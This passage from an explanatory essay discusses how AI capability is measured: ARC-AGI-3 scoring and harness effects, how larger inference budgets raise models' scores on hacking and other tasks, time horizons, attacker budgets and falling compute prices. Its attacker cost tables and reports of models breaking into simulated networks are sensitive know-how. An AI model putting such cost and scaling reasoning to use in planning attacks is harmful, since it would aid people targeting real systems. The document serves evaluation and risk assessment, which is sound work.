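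ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but isn't told the rules or even the goal. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists data, time, compute and risk as resources that an intelligent system should use sparingly. It then combines all four into one measure, the number of actions the player takes to finish each level on first seeing the game.

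A player who tries things blindly takes more actions, so the count penalizes brute force within the game. But it measures computation only indirectly. Reasoning and internal tool calls don't count as actions, and the game doesn't change until the player moves, so slow thinking doesn't lower the score. The same is true in Legg and Hutter's environments.

The score for a level starts with the human baseline. Ten members of the public try each game. For each level, the foundation ranks those who finished it by the number of actions they took, and uses the middle person, or the slower of the middle two if the number is even. The formula for level l is:

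S<sub>l</sub> = min(1.15, h<sub>l</sub> / a<sub>l</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

Here h<sub>l</sub> is the human baseline and a<sub>l</sub> is the number of actions the AI system took. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that doesn't finish the level scores zero. The cap of 1.15 limits how much a system can gain from an unusually quick solution. The paper's text gives the maximum level score as 115%, but squaring 1.15 gives about 132%.

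Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on up to 5, and the game's score is the weighted average. It can't exceed the weighted fraction of levels that the system finished. The final score is the average over all games. For example:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
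| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | unfinished | 0% |

The weighted total is 1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 = 4.75 out of 15, so the system scores 31.7%. It would score 66.7% if finishing a level earned full credit regardless of the number of actions.

To save money, the foundation stops a system when it has taken five times as many actions as the median person. A finished level is therefore worth at least about 4%, so a model that finished every level would score at least that much overall. When the test came out, the highest score by a leading model was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%, so these models were leaving most levels unfinished. A system would score 0.50% if it finished only the easy first level of each game and took about 3.7 times as many actions as the baseline.

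The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. This is not an average person's score. For the earlier tests, Vahdati and colleagues cite studies in which an average online worker solved 77% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks and an average test-taker solved 60% of ARC-AGI-2.

### How scores rose within six months

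*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the foundation's best verified score by July 2026 was 7.78%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the low score partly to the software that connected the model to the games. When OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, its score tripled. With these changes, it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had previously got past the first.

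Zeng and colleagues built more elaborate software of this kind, called a harness. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. It reached about 99% with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are for the public games, which are easier than the private ones, and the researchers used a stronger model or setting to rerun any game with a score below 80. The results still show that models could play far better than their official scores suggested.

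Then in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on private games with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. With the standard software, raising the reasoning setting from medium to maximum increased the score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also cut the cost of the whole test from $48,090 to $26,098, because the model needed fewer moves. A rule that penalized the amount of reasoning per move would have counted against the cheaper setting.

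### What counts as prior knowledge?

Neither leading models nor people start from scratch when they solve an ARC puzzle from three examples. The models have already learned from enormous amounts of text, and people have the results of evolution and years of childhood. If a model's pretraining counts as experience, a person's upbringing presumably should too.

Chollet's formula handles part of this problem well. It adds priors and experience, so moving pretraining from one category to the other may not matter much. It also counts only information relevant to the task, so a million novels in a model's training data would count for little on a task about completing symmetrical grids. According to the foundation's paper, language models without extended reasoning still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1 despite all their pretraining, which supports this point.

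The reply is less convincing for models that have trained on similar puzzles. In one case the paper describes, Gemini 3 Deep Think was given a grid of numbers and referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colors, but the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or any colors. The foundation believes leading models have learned from large numbers of ARC-like tasks, either by accident or because developers generated them deliberately. Private test puzzles don't solve this if they closely resemble the public ones, so the foundation made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 substantially different.

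Joseph Chen, whose philosophical work on defining intelligence was discussed earlier, makes the related criticism that the definition relies on assumptions about prior knowledge and resources. One criterion Chen takes from Carnap is exactness, which requires that a term mean the same thing for people and machines. "Memory" fails this test, since an engineer can add memory to a computer but not to a person. "Experience" seems to have the same problem, because there is no obvious unit for measuring both a childhood and a training run. Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions.

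Chollet concedes that measuring all of a system's prior knowledge would generally be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems that have similar priors and the same scope, and that reach the same level of skill. These conditions make the definition quite useful for comparing two learning methods trained on the same data, but they make it much harder to defend claims that a model learns more or less efficiently than a person.

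A different objection is that learning is only one part of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a conversation, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. One speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, whereas acquiring skills is a process. Suppose one doctor takes five years to learn to diagnose a group of diseases and another takes ten, after which they are equally good. The first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, other things being equal, but a patient has no reason to prefer either doctor.

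### One kind of puzzle

ARC-AGI could also be measuring how well systems solve puzzles on colored grids. GPT-5.6 Sol's mathematical success is good evidence that a low score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't mean low ability elsewhere. High scores can also be misleading. In one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had designed around a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness, which had supplied a strategy that worked only in some games.

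The foundation replies by keeping specially designed harnesses off its official leaderboard, because it wants to measure how well a general-purpose model handles something new. It also argues that ARC-AGI-1 has a good record, because it revealed the arrival of reasoning models when other tests did not. This record is decent evidence that the puzzles track something broader, but it doesn't meet Chollet's own requirement that a test's designers measure the statistical relationship between success on the test and success on a range of real tasks.

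Predictions based on these results have also held up poorly. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were still science fiction. According to Faisal, the foundation cited AI proofs of famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, in its December announcement. The foundation now says that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once people have formalized them, and its next test will measure the ability to create new ideas.

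People may still disagree about such cases even when they all accept the results. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems have artificial general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Aguilera Briones found that evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under definitions based on performance, but not under definitions based on acquiring skills. Performance and skill acquisition are different things, so a better test of one can't settle a dispute about the other.

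### Did dangerous models score low?

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The model appears to have no public score on ARC-AGI-3, but a score near zero would make it a clear example of a system that learned inefficiently and was dangerous anyway. Zeng and colleagues' chart of results through July includes Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, but not Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5. The highest verified score was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July, which suggests that Mythos Preview might have scored low too, though it may have been better at the games than the models the foundation tested.

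Its abilities in other areas are better documented. It found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw described earlier. In June, the independent evaluator METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities with these tasks, although the model sometimes misread subtle instructions.

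OpenAI considered GPT-6 Astra extremely dangerous, placing it at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Astra also learned the ARC-AGI-3 games efficiently, outperforming the median person on nearly every level. The other model has no published result, so the public record doesn't establish that dangerous models scored low.

A low score is still not a good reason to feel reassured. Chollet and colleagues argue that current AI can reliably automate a task if the training data covers the subject well and the system can check whether an answer is right. Many kinds of hacking meet both conditions, since code and reports of past flaws are widely available and a system can check whether an attack worked. Their own argument therefore suggests that a model could be very good at breaking into computers even if it is bad at unfamiliar games.

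GPT-5.6 Sol's results also show that a discount for slow learning would be unstable. If a developer had multiplied the model's danger score by its ARC-AGI-3 score, changing two settings in the game software would have tripled the adjusted danger score without making any attack easier. Even a correct judgment that leading models learned inefficiently would soon have been outdated, because the best score with the standard software rose from 7.78% to 62.7% between July and September.

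Chollet himself says that performance on a task is the right measure when people want a system only for that exact task, such as playing chess. An attacker who wants code that works against one hospital's computers is in the same position, and does not need the system to be able to learn other tasks.

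## How measured capability changes with the compute spent

An attacker who needs one working attack can let a model work for longer, or have it start from scratch many times and keep any attempt that succeeds. Evaluators face the same choice when they set the compute budget for a test. In 2026, AISI found that this budget can determine which tasks a model seems able to do and how fast AI seems to be improving.

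### One long attempt or many separate ones

Suppose an evaluator has 50 million tokens to spend on a task. One long attempt gives the model room to explore, notice its mistakes and correct them, which researchers call serial scaling. The evaluator could instead start ten attempts of 5 million tokens each and count the task as solved if any of them works. This is parallel scaling, and a simple formula gives the chance that it succeeds:

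P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

- **p** is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.
- **k** is the number of attempts.
- **(1 − p)<sup>k</sup>** is the chance that every attempt fails.
- **P** is the chance that at least one succeeds.

Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and costs $2 to attempt.

| Attempts | Cost of making them all | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | 1% |
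| 69 | $138 | 50% |
| 100 | $200 | 63% |
| 300 | $600 | 95% |

The expected cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 1% of the time, that is $2 / 0.01 = $200. METR (2026), a review of ways to measure AI ability, takes this formula from a 2025 paper by Erol and colleagues. An attacker who stops at the first success will spend $200 on average. A budget of $600 gives the attacker a 95% chance of succeeding, so a model that fails 99 times out of 100 is fairly dependable at that budget.

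The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. An average over many targets can hide differences in that chance. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt of breaking each of ten programs and no chance of breaking another 90. Its average success rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that 300 attempts at each program would break about 95 of the 100, but they would break only the ten. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts on each individual problem. The average across a whole set of problems improves much more slowly.

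The attacker also has to recognize a success. METR quotes a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of samples grew ten-thousandfold. But on problems without an automatic checker, the usual methods of picking out the correct answer stopped improving after several hundred samples. Someone who tries 300 attacks on a program can see which one gets in, but a novice with 300 laboratory protocols might need weeks to test each one, so the extra protocols would be of little use.

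Serial scaling has no formula this simple, and it isn't always better than parallel scaling. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model did better on competitive programming problems at every token budget when it repeatedly checked and revised one solution than when it wrote many separate ones. Revising 16 solutions in parallel did best. But *SPIRAL* (2026) reports that single lines of reasoning stopped improving, while methods that combined many parallel attempts kept improving with larger budgets. To find the most a model can do, an evaluator may therefore have to try both.

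### AISI's experiments

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published tests of models on their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, in each of which the model acts and sees the result. AISI also let the models summarize their earlier work so that long attempts would not overflow their memory. Models released in November 2025 could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Older models also improved with larger budgets, but much less.

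McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended this work to other subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five public tests. Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. In the other five, it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. An attempt ended early if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

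Four of the tests mark each task as solved or unsolved, and the researchers counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, gives partial credit based on criteria written by physicians, so they used the highest-scoring answer. The table shows how much the average score rose from evaluators' typical budget to this study's much larger one. Its last column compares one attempt that uses all of the larger budget with ten attempts that share it.

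| Test | Typical budget, in tokens | Budget in this study | Gain in points | Success with one attempt, and with ten sharing the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5%, 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7%, 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7%, 72.0% |
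| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3%, 70.1% |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1%, 78.4% |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely among models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only twelve problems. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because evaluators already use generous budgets for them. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarizes this research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%.

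McFadyen and colleagues also analyzed AISI's results on 71 narrow cyber tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. Ten models, from OpenAI's o3 to Claude Mythos Preview, had five attempts at each task with up to 50 million tokens, and an attempt succeeded if the model captured the flag. All ten models were still improving at the limit. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, so a test with a lower limit would have missed those successes.

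Five models also attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens. The researchers scored each model by the number of steps it completed. Three of the five were still improving at the token limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stopped improving, apparently because it could not get any further, while Mythos Preview had leveled off after completing most of the steps.

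### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared the tokens an AI agent needs for a task with the time the task takes a skilled person, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. For each task, it took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, whichever model produced it. The tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the human time, though individual tasks varied a lot.

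AISI roughly estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens to do a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures can only be orders of magnitude, because token use rises faster than the length of the work. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, but millions of tokens are at least 100 times as many as thousands. AISI promised a paper on this relationship, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

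If the relationship holds, an agent with a fixed budget will fail the longest tasks first. Suppose an agent needs a million tokens for each hour of human work. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, it will fail every task longer than two and a half hours, even if it could solve them all with a larger budget. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

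This is especially important for evaluators who express capability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability. They measure length by how long the task takes a skilled person, not by how long the model works. To estimate a horizon, they fit a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses a logistic curve, which one can write as:

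P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

- **P** is the model's chance of completing the task.
- **t** is the time the task takes a skilled person.
- **h** is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, P is one half.
- **β** controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of succeeding at a 1-hour task and a 20% chance of succeeding at a 16-hour task. Its 50% time horizon is 4 hours and its 80% time horizon is 1 hour.

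AISI usually reports the 80% horizon. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put this horizon at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on narrow cyber tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. When AISI later raised the limit to 50 million tokens, its estimate for the most capable models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The models were the same, so an evaluator who reported only the 2-hour estimate would give a very different impression of their capability from one who reported only the 14-hour estimate.

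The 14-hour figure is quite uncertain. In May, the longest task in AISI's narrow suite would have taken an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would have taken eight hours or more. Unless AISI has added longer tasks since, 14 hours is an extrapolation beyond the longest task in the test. AISI had explained that it kept the lower limit partly because models otherwise succeeded too often for it to calculate their horizons.

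Other researchers have found a similarly large effect, however. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had 50% horizons of about three hours with 2 million tokens in tests by the firm Lyptus Research. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the research, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers reran its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. Some of this gain may have come from the second try itself, since the researchers didn't rerun the tasks the model had passed.

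### How the budget changes the trend

Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so the horizon seemed to grow faster at that budget. For models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI's earlier estimate at the lower limit was that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, which is about sixfold growth in a year. If the trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold in a year.

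*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could more than double or halve the horizons, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. AISI's result suggests that a trend can depend heavily on the token limit even when errors in the human times have little effect on it.

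Equal proportional increases in a time horizon may not represent equal improvements either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

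These measurements are also becoming harder to make. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that evaluators can check.

### Where extra compute doesn't help

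All six models that McFadyen and colleagues ran on HealthBench stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack, and little where feedback is weak or absent. The researchers say their software or grading method might also explain the HealthBench result.

When ten attempts shared the budget, and a conversation counted as a success if any attempt produced a good enough answer, the success rate on HealthBench rose from 50.1% to 78.4%. However, a patient who received ten different answers wouldn't know which one to trust. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most tests, and fell furthest on HealthBench. Models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

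Feedback also explains much of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. Allowing the model to submit more answers added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without it. The hacking tests gave this kind of feedback, which is realistic if an attacker can immediately see whether an attack worked, but less so if the attacker has to wait weeks for the result of a laboratory experiment.

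More tokens and a newer model don't guarantee a better result. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. It has promised a paper on this too, but none seems to have appeared. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash used 796 million tokens on the 120 tasks, while Gemini 3.7 Flash used 486 million. Yet in the second trial, after the models had received feedback, the newer model fully completed 14 tasks and the older one completed 19. Developers therefore can't assume that a new model will retain every dangerous ability of the old one, or that they can tell from an average score which abilities have changed.

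### When a score is only a lower bound

If a model's capability curve is still rising when evaluators stop, its score is a lower bound on what it could achieve with more compute. METR's review notes that a single score is enough if the curve levels off early. Evaluators therefore need to know how steep the curve is where they stopped.

McFadyen and colleagues measure this by comparing the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

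g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log<sub>10</sub>2

The result, g, is the number of percentage points a model would gain from a tenfold increase in budget if it kept improving at the same rate. The researchers treat a value below one point as a sign that the curve has leveled off. Suppose a model scores 42% with 25 million tokens and 45% with 50 million. Then g is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points. If the developer's threshold is 50%, the model is below it but would reach it at about 158 million tokens at this rate, which a report of only the 45% score would not show.

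Extrapolating is risky because a curve can flatten or jump. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance leveled off beyond some number of tokens for models from every period it examined, although that number grew over time. Running the larger test would be safer but expensive. One of AISI's full evaluations consists of five attempts at each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. At the average of $10 per attempt that AISI reported in March, this costs more than $5,000 for one model, and the hardest tasks need even larger budgets.

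To save money, an evaluator might choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, which AISI suggests as a way to avoid paying for unproductive tokens. AISI found that this cost is high when the budget is very small, falls as the model begins to succeed, and rises again as hopeless attempts run on. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts:

| Spending limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
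|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| $5 | 25 | $475 | $19 |
| $50 | 30 | $3,700 | $123 |

The $5 limit is the most economical, but it misses five successes, which could include the only attacks on the best-defended targets. It is therefore useful for estimating what an attack might typically cost, but too low for measuring the most a model can do.

A score also stops being a lower bound if the test gives the model help that an attacker would not have. A model that passes only because the test software confirms each correct answer may do worse in real use, however large the budget. Because the lower bound holds only under the test's conditions, evaluators have to report the feedback and the number of attempts as well as the number of tokens.

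### Is this brute force?

AISI found that older models gain much less than newer ones from the same token budget. This shows that compute isn't enough by itself, but it doesn't show how the newer models use it. A model that needs 50 million tokens to break into a system might just be trying everything until something works, and repeated guessing would produce the same gap between generations if the newer model guessed better. With 300 attempts, a model with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds 95% of the time, while one with a 0.01% chance succeeds only 3% of the time.

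The link between tokens and human time is better evidence. If an agent chose blindly among ten options at each step, every additional step would multiply the work by ten, and a task twice as long would take vastly more than twice as many tokens. Aaronson distinguishes this exponential growth from manageable growth, and AISI's results are much closer to manageable growth. However, AISI could count tokens only for tasks that some model had solved. Any task that needs far more tokens than evaluators have allowed is missing from the data, so the true growth may be steeper.

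The same finding explains how steady progress can require exponentially more compute even when an agent isn't relying on brute force. In AISI's March tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Suppose a test has ten tasks that take a person one hour, ten that take two, ten that take four and ten that take eight. If an agent needs tokens in proportion to human time, each doubling of the budget lets it finish ten more tasks, so its success rate rises in equal steps.

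*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, is the paper AISI promised on how these curves arise from individual tasks. It found that the number of tokens needed to solve a given task varies fairly little between runs on a logarithmic scale. Repeated guessing would vary much more. If every attempt has the same small chance of success, a 90% chance of at least one success takes about 22 times as many attempts as a 10% chance. The narrower range suggests that the agent is working through a task that requires a certain amount of effort, and the paper concludes that serial scaling is a different process from parallel scaling.

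McFadyen and colleagues' comparison of long and short attempts supports the same conclusion. On FrontierMath and the two software tests, ten short attempts did better than one long attempt only when the total budget was close to its limit. Newer models also benefited less from restarts. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, which would be surprising if their long attempts were a series of independent guesses.

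Long attempts can still become wasteful. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) studied open-ended tasks, including programming contests, where a solution can keep getting better. The agents improved quickly at first, then slowed, and eventually did worse than independent attempts that used the same number of tokens. Human contestants in past competitions kept improving. So an agent may use its first few million tokens productively but gain less from its last few million than it would have by starting again.

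Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why models now use more compute. They may be attempting larger tasks, or using more compute for the same amount of work. An agent that spends $10 on a task that would take an expert ten minutes is spending far more, relative to the size of the task, than one that spends $10 on a ten-hour task. Redwood thinks most recent progress probably does not depend on an unsustainable increase in spending relative to task size.

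A recent test fits that view. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI had not deliberately planted a route into the network, so the models had to find their own. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours and 18 minutes and costing an estimated $50. No security team defended the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Even with these advantages, the model's success in all 12 attempts did not depend on one lucky attempt among hundreds.

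## Who can afford the compute, and for how long it stays expensive

Almost anyone with access to a model can pay for a network break-in that costs $50, but few people can pay for one that costs $5 million, and most of those who can could hire human hackers instead. This is the strongest argument for counting cost in a measure of danger, because a capability is less dangerous when fewer of the people who want to cause harm can afford to use it.

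Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a capability if they had the money. 900 of them could spend up to $1,000, 90 could spend up to $100,000, and 10 could spend millions. If each use costs $50, all 1,000 are potential attackers. At $50,000 per use, only 100 are, and at $5 million, at most 10 are. An expensive attack may also be easier to notice. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) consider in *Position* whether cloud companies could watch for unusual surges in computation, but they are unsure whether misuse would require enough computation to stand out.

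The argument has three premises: evaluators know roughly what attackers can spend, the capability will stay expensive, and each use costs about as much as the first.

### What attackers can spend

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, write that a model's maximum capability is increasingly hard to establish, because users can keep adding computation, better software and their own data after the developer has finished testing. They say developers are therefore increasingly asking "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" To answer that, developers need figures for how much money and time the actor has.

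*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* gives budget figures for attackers, drawing on the costs of past attacks, adjusted to 2026 dollars, and on a report by the research organization RAND about protecting AI models from theft. The table below applies these budgets to Systems A and B from the earlier example, which each break 60% of the programs they attack, at $5 and $5,000 per program respectively. It assumes that the attacker spends the whole budget on computation and doesn't run out of targets.

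| Attacker | Evidence about budgets | Budget used here | Programs broken with System A | Programs broken with System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled individual | Up to $10,000 over a few weeks (RAND) | $10,000 | 1,200 | 1 |
| Criminal group | $1 million to $10 million (campaigns by the Conti ransomware group) | $1 million | 120,000 | 120 |
| State | Over $10 million (a preliminary estimate) | $10 million | 1.2 million | 1,200 |

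The individual can attack only two programs with System B, but has an 84% chance of breaking at least one. The price limits how many attacks they can make much more than whether they can attack at all. Evaluators' budgets look small by comparison, since the individual could pay for about a thousand of AISI's $10 attempts at hacking tasks.

These budgets are rough and may understate what attackers could spend. The taxonomy relies heavily on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Nearly all of them cost less than $50,000, but the plotters may have been able to raise much more for a more effective method. The type of attacker is also a poor guide to the budget. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in today's money, but Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, spent about $69 million on its program to make the nerve agent sarin, which puts it in the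 tier that the taxonomy associates with states.

Criminals who expect a profit can spend more than they start with. If a successful break-in brings in $100,000 on average, one success with System B pays for about twelve more. Someone who uses a stolen account may pay nothing for computation. Some attackers also have advantages that are hard to buy, such as a government's private collection of undisclosed software flaws.

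Evaluators can be fairly confident that many attackers could spend thousands of dollars on compute, but they have much less reason to assume that no attacker could spend millions.

### How fast prices have fallen

Costs might stay high if progress depends on using more computation for every answer. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on feedback about its own attempts, mostly helps by letting models make productive use of longer outputs. Users would have to keep paying for those outputs. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly.

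Estimates of how quickly the price falls vary widely. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching leading models' scores on six benchmarks had fallen over three years. The declines ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions falling 40-fold a year. The steepest declines had occurred in the most recent year, and Epoch was less sure that those would continue. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate is 73-fold a year.

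Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) included almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch's analysis. It focused on models that offered the best performance for their price and found that the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. This cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

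The price of a particular capability can fall much faster than the average. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives an example from Epoch's data. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a difficult science exam for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna got roughly the same score for $0.0004 a question, so the price fell more than 80-fold a year.

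Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a different method and found a far slower decline. Zhu estimated from 21,024 posted prices and 4,605 benchmark scores that the list price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%.

These rates imply very different delays before a dangerous task becomes cheap. If the cost falls by a factor of f each year, the time it takes to fall from C<sub>0</sub> to C<sub>1</sub> is:

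t = log(C<sub>0</sub>/C<sub>1</sub>) / log f years

Going from $100,000 to $1,000 is a 100-fold decline.

| Estimate | Decline per year | Time for a $100,000 task to cost $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, fastest | 900-fold | 8 months |
| Ruiloba Portilla, median | 73-fold | 13 months |
| Epoch AI, matching GPT-4 on science questions | 40-fold | 15 months |
| Roodman | 13-fold | 22 months |
| Epoch AI, slowest | 9-fold | 25 months |
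| *The Price of Progress*, slowest | 5-fold | 34 months |
| Zhu | 40% | 9 years |

Roodman's estimate is probably the most useful of these for thinking about attackers, because it is recent and tracks the cheapest way to get a result, which is what an attacker would look for. Zhu's main index tracks prices across the whole market, and because it uses the price per token, it misses savings from models that need fewer tokens. Zhu also tried to measure the cost of completing whole tasks, but had data for only 14 of the 87 models behind Roodman's trend, too few to test that trend.

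Some attackers may be able to wait for prices to fall. The taxonomy cites a study of 272 terrorist cases in which a quarter took 286 days or more to plan. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a $100,000 task would cost about $13,000 after 286 days.

### Why one dangerous task may not follow the trend

All these estimates rely on benchmarks, so if developers train newer, cheaper models on the benchmark questions, capability will seem to get cheaper faster than it does. Zhu found signs consistent with memorization in six of the nine benchmarks the test could check. Without those six, the estimated decline in cost shrank from 40% a year to about 29%, and the plausible range included no decline. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

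Prices also tend to fall in steps, when new models come out. Two months in 2025 accounted for half of the total decline in Zhu's index, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. The posted price of any particular model fell by only about 7% a year. A developer might therefore be right that its own model will remain an expensive way to carry out an attack, but a competitor could at any time release a model that does it for a hundredth of the price.

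The same model can become cheaper to use if somebody finds a better way to run it. Goemans and colleagues point out that software built around a model can greatly improve its performance at low cost, and that once people know how to build this software, the method spreads freely.

The cost of using AI for hacking may fall faster than the cost of the average AI task, because companies compete to sell models that are good at programming, and many of the same skills are useful for hacking. The cost of using AI to develop biological weapons may fall more slowly if developers filter hazardous material out of the training data of their cheaper models. Those models may then lack the relevant knowledge even when they match older models on general science tests.

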